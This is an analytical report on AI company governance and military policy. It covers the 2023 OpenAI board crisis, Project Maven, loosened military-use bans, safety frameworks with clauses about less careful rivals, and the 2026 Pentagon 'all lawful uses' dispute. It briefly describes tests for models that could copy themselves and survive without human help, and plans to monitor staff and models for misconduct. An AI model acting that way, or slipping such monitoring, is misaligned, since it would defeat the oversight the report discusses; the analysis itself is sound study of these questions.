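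The former directors' later accounts also raise safety concerns. According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified that Altman told the board that the company's safety reviewers had examined three variants of ChatGPT when they had examined only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives a similar account of three additions to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2023. If this is right, the complaint about honesty was partly a complaint about safety, because a board cannot oversee safety reviews if it can't believe what the chief executive tells it about them.

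Altman said that he was not trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Murati's testimony supports the directors. She said that he told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But her evidence and Sutskever's memo are not independent, because many of the memo's screenshots and allegations came from her. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked several of the claims and did not know whether one of the disputed models had gone through safety review.

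### Why the board lost

One explanation is that investors and employees, acting to protect their financial interests, defeated a board set up to protect safety. The share sale, Microsoft's offer and Microsoft's part in choosing directors fit this account. But Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. The trial did not settle the question, because the jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Fortune (2026).

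The other explanation is that the board lost its staff's trust by explaining itself badly. It accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving an example, and Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation either. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had a reason for silence, since publishing their evidence would have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of it and was by then running the company. As a result, the employees who demanded Altman's return had not seen the case against him, so their letter is weak evidence of whether the case was sound.

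The order of events gives some support to this second account. Scott told colleagues that weekend that many employees had already promised Altman and Brockman to resign. Microsoft had not yet made its public offer, so they were threatening to give up valuable shares with no assurance of compensation. Loyalty or anger must have moved some of them, although threatening to resign could also protect their shares by forcing the board to back down. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own shares, which evidence from the case valued at about $4 billion. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes a different reason for his reversal, that he did not want OpenAI "to be destroyed".

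A clear explanation might have kept enough employees on the board's side, but it would have been less persuasive after Sunday night, when Microsoft's offer removed most of what they stood to lose by leaving. The offer also changed what the board could achieve by holding firm. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever. Her answer makes sense if OpenAI's collapse would have stopped its work. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, they would have continued that work under a company the nonprofit did not control, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

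None of the people Nadella suggested for the new board had a background in AI safety. Musk's lawyer asked him why, and he answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

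## From refusing military work to competing for it, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, five years before the crisis at OpenAI, Google's employees showed that staff could overrule management by making the company give up a Pentagon contract for AI software. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons. By July 2025 it had dropped that promise, and that month the Pentagon announced awards to Google and three other frontier developers.

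### Project Maven

Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch when Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) made its first task to detect and classify objects in footage from the campaign against Islamic State and alert analysts to them. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, wanted software that recognised 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work. The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports that he did not expect AI to select targets "any time soon". He thought the Pentagon could build a system like Maven only with commercial partners.

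Google won a Pentagon contract in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, March 2018) made that role public. Google told the reporters it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, for use on unclassified images. It said a person would review whatever the software flagged and that the uses were "non-offensive". The digital rights group EFF pointed out that Google also seemed to be lending the Pentagon its engineers and expertise, which would mean it was providing more than ordinary software.

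More than 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter of protest, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). In the letter, reprinted in South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018), the employees asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees answered that the military could easily use it to help with both once Google delivered it. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

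Academics raised further objections in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter from ICRAC, which campaigns for limits on military robots. The letter had 1,179 signatures by late June. American forces sometimes chose whom to kill based on patterns of behaviour in surveillance footage, and the signatories argued that more accurate image recognition would not make such killings lawful or accountable. They also expected that commanders who came to trust the software would reduce human review of its results.

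On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would complete the 18-month contract, which ended in March 2019, but would not seek another. She conceded that the backlash had driven the decision, according to The Washington Times (2018), which cites the technology site Gizmodo. Few other cases in this history have such direct evidence that pressure, in this case from employees, changed a decision. Google gave up little existing income, as executives valued the contract at $9 million, but The Intercept reported that the company had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

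### What Google promised

Greene had told employees in April, while the protest was growing, that Google was drafting ethical principles, according to Fortune (2018). The company published them in June. Google undertook not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", although Google could accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
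- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

This was much less than the employees had asked for. Software that sorts drone video can contribute to an air strike even if its principal purpose is not to injure people, so the weapons clause did not clearly rule out another Project Maven. The surveillance clause depended on norms that Google did not specify. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In judging a possible use, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a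 custom one.

In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computers. He described the handover as consistent with Google's AI Principles, according to The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email. The protest had therefore ended Google's custom work for Maven, but not the project itself or all of Google's involvement in it. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military contracts, later took up the project, according to Fortune (2024).

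### OpenAI narrows its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version barred customers from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it no longer excluded military work as a category. OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it public.

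OpenAI first said that it had wanted a clearer, more readable policy. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, then said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new wording would allow it to discuss them. His statement is good evidence that OpenAI changed the policy partly to work with military customers, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had pushed for the change. Only two months earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most of the AI products on offer were not mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

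There was a reasonable case for narrower wording, because the old ban seemed to cover even an army clerk who used ChatGPT to fill in a purchase order. The Intercept found signs that military staff were already using it for paperwork. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and added exceptions for office work and cybersecurity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is lawful.

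In October 2024 the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) explained its position the same day. Its policies still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and two internal teams would review each proposed national security use. OpenAI had in mind uses such as logistics, translation and research into reducing civilian harm.

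Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to defend American and allied troops against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). The models would help soldiers detect and assess an incoming drone and respond within seconds or minutes. Responding usually means disabling or destroying the drone, so the deal seems to fit OpenAI's rule against destroying property only if the rule makes an exception for self-defence.

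Some OpenAI employees doubted that the company could confine the technology to drones and asked how it would stop Anduril's customers from using it against aircraft with people on board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. OpenAI replied that the work covered only systems that protect American soldiers from drone attacks, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. The deal went ahead. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Usage Policies* still barred developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones.

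### Exceptions at Meta and Anthropic, a deletion at Google

Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, banned military use. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Because people run Llama on their own computers, Meta cannot close their accounts or easily see what they do, so the ban had not stopped these researchers. It had still deterred American contractors, who had to comply with the licence.

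Anthropic had already begun making exceptions for selected government customers. In June 2024 it said some agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed, but it kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and designing or using weapons. In November it agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. Officials would use the model through Palantir's software, and Amazon would supply computers that the government had approved for information classified up to secret.

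Google went further in February 2025 and removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue, so an employee who objected to a weapons project could no longer cite a sentence that excluded it. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights, and said it would proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. Much of the 2018 language survived, but as aims to weigh against others.

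Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. OpenAI had written almost the same words in October. The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid called the change a betrayal because, it said, the restrictions had been concessions to the workers who protested against Maven. The timing in 2018 supports the group's account of the restrictions' origin, although Google had said in March, before the employees published their letter, that it was working on policies and safeguards for military use.

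All four companies changed the rules on who could use their models and for what. These changes moved many of the remaining limits on military use from public promises to private contracts. They did not alter the tests for dangerous capabilities in the companies' safety frameworks.

### The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements ran for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025).

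Anthropic described its award as an other transaction agreement for a prototype. Congress created this type of agreement so that the Pentagon could deal with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. It is exempt from most procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate terms such as who owns the resulting software. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon chose the supplier competitively, the Pentagon can follow a small first award with a much larger one for full production, without holding another competition.

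The prototypes were to be "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps and uses other software to do it. For example, an agent might collect maintenance records, find the aircraft that need a part and draft the order for an officer to approve. CDAO wanted such systems for combat missions, intelligence and office administration. It preferred commercial products to ones the Pentagon would have to commission, much as Cukor had in 2017.

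Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, each company would receive an average of $100 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so this would add about 0.03%. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of roughly $10 billion by June 2025, so the award would add about 1%. Google had hoped to make $250 million a year from Maven alone.

Access to classified networks was worth more than the money. The military does much of its intelligence analysis and operational planning on networks cut off from the public internet. A model can run there only on approved computers, and its supplier needs staff with security clearances. These requirements keep competitors out, and they limited Google in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft offered cloud services for secret data and Google did not. Anthropic's arrangement with Palantir and Amazon gave it a position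 on these networks before the July awards.

Once officials have built their work around a model, replacing it is slow and expensive. This gives the supplier some bargaining power, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to resist limits that could interrupt an operation. Classified work also makes it harder for a developer to enforce its usage policy, because the developer may be unable to see what users ask the model to do. Both sides therefore have more reason to care about the wording of the contract, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over that wording in early 2026.

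CDAO was already supplying generative AI models through other military software, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left. Despite that departure, Kelly (2025), the head of Google's federal business, presented the July award as a continuation of the company's "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

### Why the companies changed their minds

The companies emphasized rivalry with China in their explanations. OpenAI and Anduril warned that the United States could lose the technological advantage its security depends on. But this argument was already familiar when Google withdrew from Maven. Cukor had spoken of an "AI arms race" in 2017, and a Pentagon advisory board had compared the race to adopt AI with the development of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Rivalry alone therefore cannot explain the reversal, although the argument may have become more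 persuasive as Chinese models improved. Supporters of military work can argue that American companies' refusals do not restrain China's army, and they can cite the Llama case as an example. However, the race models suggest that developers and governments accept more danger when they regard second place as a disaster.

OpenAI and Google also argued that democratic governments should have the best technology. The researchers who wrote to Google in 2018 did not consider that argument sufficient. They thought Google would betray its users around the world if it gave their personal data to one country's military. They also doubted that voters could oversee killings that the government kept secret. In its later principles for national security work, OpenAI says that it is "not elected" and is no substitute for government oversight. That is a good reason for a company not to make defence policy,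 but it does not oblige a company to sell everything the military asks for.

The documentary evidence for revenue as a motive is strongest for Google, whose executives discussed an expected $250 million a year in messages that later leaked. The companies said little about money in their public explanations in 2024 and 2025, and the contracts were too small to matter much at the time. The prospect of larger orders could still have influenced them. OpenAI was looking for government customers by October 2024, and Fortune linked its hiring of a security chief from Palantir to that effort.

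The companies hoped to influence how armed forces used AI by supplying it. OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that it wanted to help set norms for safe use. Project Maven offers some support for this view, since the work continued after Google left and Google lost whatever influence it had. The protesters had anticipated the argument that others would do the work anyway, and replied that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies". They were concerned with Google's own conduct, whether or not another company would replace it.

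The Pentagon signed similar agreements with four developers. This limited each developer's influence, because the Pentagon could threaten to replace any one of them, except perhaps on a classified network where the others had not yet installed their models. Competition gave each developer more to lose by refusing military work, and it also reduced what a developer could ask for in return for doing it.

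Khlaaf objected on technical grounds that large language models invent facts and reproduce biases, and that armies relying on them would make mistakes that killed civilians. Defenders of military AI usually reply that a person makes the final decision, as Google said of Maven. This protects civilians only if the person has the time and information to disagree with the software. OpenAI suggested that its models could help reduce civilian harm, but presented this as an area for future work and gave no results.

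Employees had less power by the time these changes came. In 2018 Google worried about losing engineers whom competitors wanted to hire. Fortune (2026) reports the view that job cuts linked to automation have since made internal protest harder. This is plausible, but OpenAI's staff had forced out most of their board in November 2023, so AI researchers still had power when enough of them agreed. The 2024 protest against the Anduril deal had less support. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April 2026 Google employees again asked the company to turn down military work, this time anything classified, because they did not trust contract language to prevent abuse. Google signed a classified deal anyway.

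## How safety commitments came to depend on what rivals do, 2023 to February 2026

While AI companies were loosening their usage policies for military customers in 2024 and 2025, some of their safety frameworks came to depend on what competitors did. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and had written that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. OpenAI added a clause about less careful rivals in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise with one that applies only if it is well ahead or if its competitors are careful too.

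### The first frameworks

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote that these pledges overlapped substantially with its precautions for models already in use, such as publishing a description of each model, enforcing a usage policy and giving people a way to report vulnerabilities. The policy also added a condition for stopping.

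Anthropic built on an idea that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was developing under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models of the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than it could build that protection, it would stop training more capable ones, delay their release, or both.

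The testing schedule left a margin for error. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that older methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model. It aimed to have models fail the test at a sixth of the dangerous level, and to test each time effective compute quadrupled. If the danger began at 600 units, a model at just under 100 would pass. At the next test it would have just under 400 and would fail, still about a third below the dangerous level.

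Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that they could support a pause in training or a long delay before release. The one exception was an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. The exception did not cover ordinary competitors. In a footnote meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were already dangerous. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

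OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind followed with *The Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Under that framework, Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life and prepares safeguards in advance, but involves outsiders only "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to Google. That month, sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. By December 2025, four more had joined them and twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

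Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, though Google DeepMind took eight months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gives the claim some support, since it credits other organisations for publishing such policies. But OpenAI also presented its framework as a way to keep its White House pledges, so it had a second reason to write one. Competitors probably did encourage each other to be more careful in this period, while the US government was also pushing them to do so.

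### Clauses about less careful rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI won't release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches Critical if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI would halt its development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

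The clause about rivals applies when another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. OpenAI's public summary mentions only models that a rival has released, but the framework also covers models that a rival has developed and not released, which outsiders would find much harder to verify.

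A sensible argument for the clause is that OpenAI's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent protects fewer people if a rival's unprotected model gives anyone the instructions. OpenAI's stricter filters may still turn away legitimate chemists.

But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each company judges only its own contribution. Suppose the first careless model raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding a quarter of a percentage point. Each can call its own increase small, although together they add a full point. The promise to stay ahead of the rival has a similar weakness, since it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company. If OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on some scale and the rival's score 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still keep the promise, and it could drop to 2 if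 the rival then fell to 1. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and it must consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

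Anthropic put its own exception in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This is close to the reasoning Anthropic had rejected in 2023, yet the company left the change out of the policy's published change log.

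| Framework | What a rival must do | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, 19 September 2023 | Be a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments; make the case public where possible |
| OpenAI 2, 15 April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires in that area | Confirm the facts; add no meaningful risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
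| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press for regulation |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Come close enough to end Anthropic's "significant lead" | End a delay that it began for safety reasons | Get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison with rivals is a major reason to proceed |

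These clauses are direct evidence that developers expected competition to affect their safeguards and planned for it, but not that any developer has lowered a safeguard for this reason.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic had already made its policy more flexible several times. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger, and raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

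In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use and stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It therefore lowered part of the standard in the month it first had to meet it, though it gave a specific technical reason. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its protections, and that a way around those protections was more likely to cause this than theft by staff.

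In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised that if it had a model that needed ASL-3 security and could not provide that security, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability until it could.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and has no such unconditional promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could help teams of experts make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats. This plan commits Anthropic to considerably less than it recommends for the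 industry, because it designed ASL-3 security mainly against thieves who do not work for a state.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model are in an appendix about competitors. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

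If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay will last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If instead strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

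Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with a careless competitor. If Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart and one competitor has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither condition for a delay is met. The condition about a lead follows the logic of the 2013 race model, but Anthropic has not said how many months make a lead significant. It might hold back a model in January because it expects no rival until the following year, then learn in April that a competitor will finish in June. It could decide that its lead had gone and proceed, although the model would be no safer than before.

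Version 3.0 also lacks Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep its finances ready for a pause in training. The company's compute commitments by late 2026 would have made that promise very hard to keep, but this doesn't show that its spending plans caused the rewrite.

Anthropic now publishes goals and reports instead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets targets for security, public policy, preventing misuse and making models behave as intended. One target is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what danger remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it.

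The Risk Reports make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without saying so. If Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its models add little to high industry-wide risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it without them.

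Anthropic must have outside experts review a report only when it covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that an informed reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days, but they cannot block a release. None of Anthropic's models required this review in February 2026, although the company had begun trials of it. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has the appendix on competitors.

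### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous, that governments acted slowly, and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

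Thresholds proved hard to apply in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and newer models are available before such trials end. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will persuade governments or rivals to act. It is a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, because the old policy already required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic says it took that precaution and that the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost to the business.

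On the strongest safeguards, Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. One objection is that this should have triggered Anthropic's 2023 promise, which was to stop if it could not build the safeguards. Anthropic answers that stopping unilaterally would achieve too little. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and changing the promise openly was more honest.

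The disagreement therefore depends on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped, and there is little evidence about that. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Gan's race model suggests that a developer that slows down alone can still reduce the risk somewhat. Anthropic's position is more convincing if its research on frontier models produces safety methods that others adopt and would not otherwise have, and less convincing if its releases push others to hurry.

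Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help the industry cooperate, since each company would know that Anthropic would not undercut it. But the promise takes effect only once all the relevant competitors are careful. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could wait for the others without breaking its promise.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want more freedom, since it was raising and spending money very quickly. Neither the policy nor the company's explanation shows how much those reasons mattered relative to its stated belief that a careful company must stay at the frontier.

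### Was the change connected to the Pentagon?

Version 3.0 took effect days before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, so the two may be connected, but neither the policy nor Anthropic's explanation of it mentions the dispute. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, which the usage policy and the contract govern. Version 3.0 deals with catastrophic risks and does not cover the usage policy, so it did not give the Pentagon the terms it wanted.

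By May 2025, two months before the Pentagon announced its contract with Anthropic, the company's policy also included the idea of lowering safeguards in response to careless rivals. The idea therefore could not have originated in the dispute of early 2026, though the dispute could still have affected the date or the final wording. Dated drafts or messages between the people who wrote the policy and those who negotiated with the Pentagon would help to settle whether it did.

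There is better evidence that the government influenced the change more generally. Anthropic cites an "anti-regulatory political climate" and a shift in policy towards competitiveness and economic growth as reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that governments would require the same safeguards of every developer by the time its models became much more dangerous. By the company's own account, the absence of regulation contributed to a weaker promise.

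### Checking whether companies keep their promises

METR compares what the published frameworks say about how companies will test for severe risks, protect their models from theft, limit misuse and hold themselves accountable. This comparison can show that companies have made similar promises, but not that they have kept them. METR also introduced this type of policy, so it has expertise but less distance from the subject than an outside auditor would have.

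Anthropic commissions a review of its own compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic could therefore pass by running the tests it promised and informing its board on time, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

Scores that combine many such checks depend heavily on what the scorer values. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would probably score higher than version 2.2 with a scorer who counts published reports and outside reviews, but it would score lower with one who counts promises to stop. A company can therefore improve its score by disclosing more while it relaxes a threshold.

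Scores are even weaker evidence of cause. Comparing the scores of developers that took on large compute commitments with the scores of those that did not would help, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and most faced several pressures at once.

Legal enforcement may cover only some of these promises. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now write separate documents to meet those laws. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and its separate legal document applies only the relevant parts. A regulator would probably find it harder to hold a company to a promise that appears only in the voluntary document, which the company can change whenever it likes,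 as OpenAI set out to do after August 2026.

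## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses, January to March 2026

Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon about military uses of Claude when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to most of this but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February the government cut Anthropic off. The same day, OpenAI reached an agreement that accepted the Pentagon's general wording and added limits.

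### The demand

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts in this order.

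On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

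Hegseth also made deployment within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying models. A new board could waive any requirement that Congress had not put into law, and he named testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may not behave as intended. Because the 30 days start at public release, the rule doesn't penalise a developer for delaying release to make a model safer, but it does discourage long additional testing of a military version.

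By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the Pentagon to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions. Anthropic made the concessions in direct response to the Pentagon's demand, which is good evidence that the demand changed what it was willing to permit. But it did not give up the two exclusions, which had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start.

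### Negotiations and threats

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 to early March. Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to.

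Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The press reported that American forces had used Claude in an operation in Venezuela. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court's order does not name the operation or explain what worried the executive. The executive may have doubted Claude's ability to do the task rather than the morality of the mission. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. The incident may have made officials more suspicious, but it is weak evidence that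 Anthropic wanted to direct operations.

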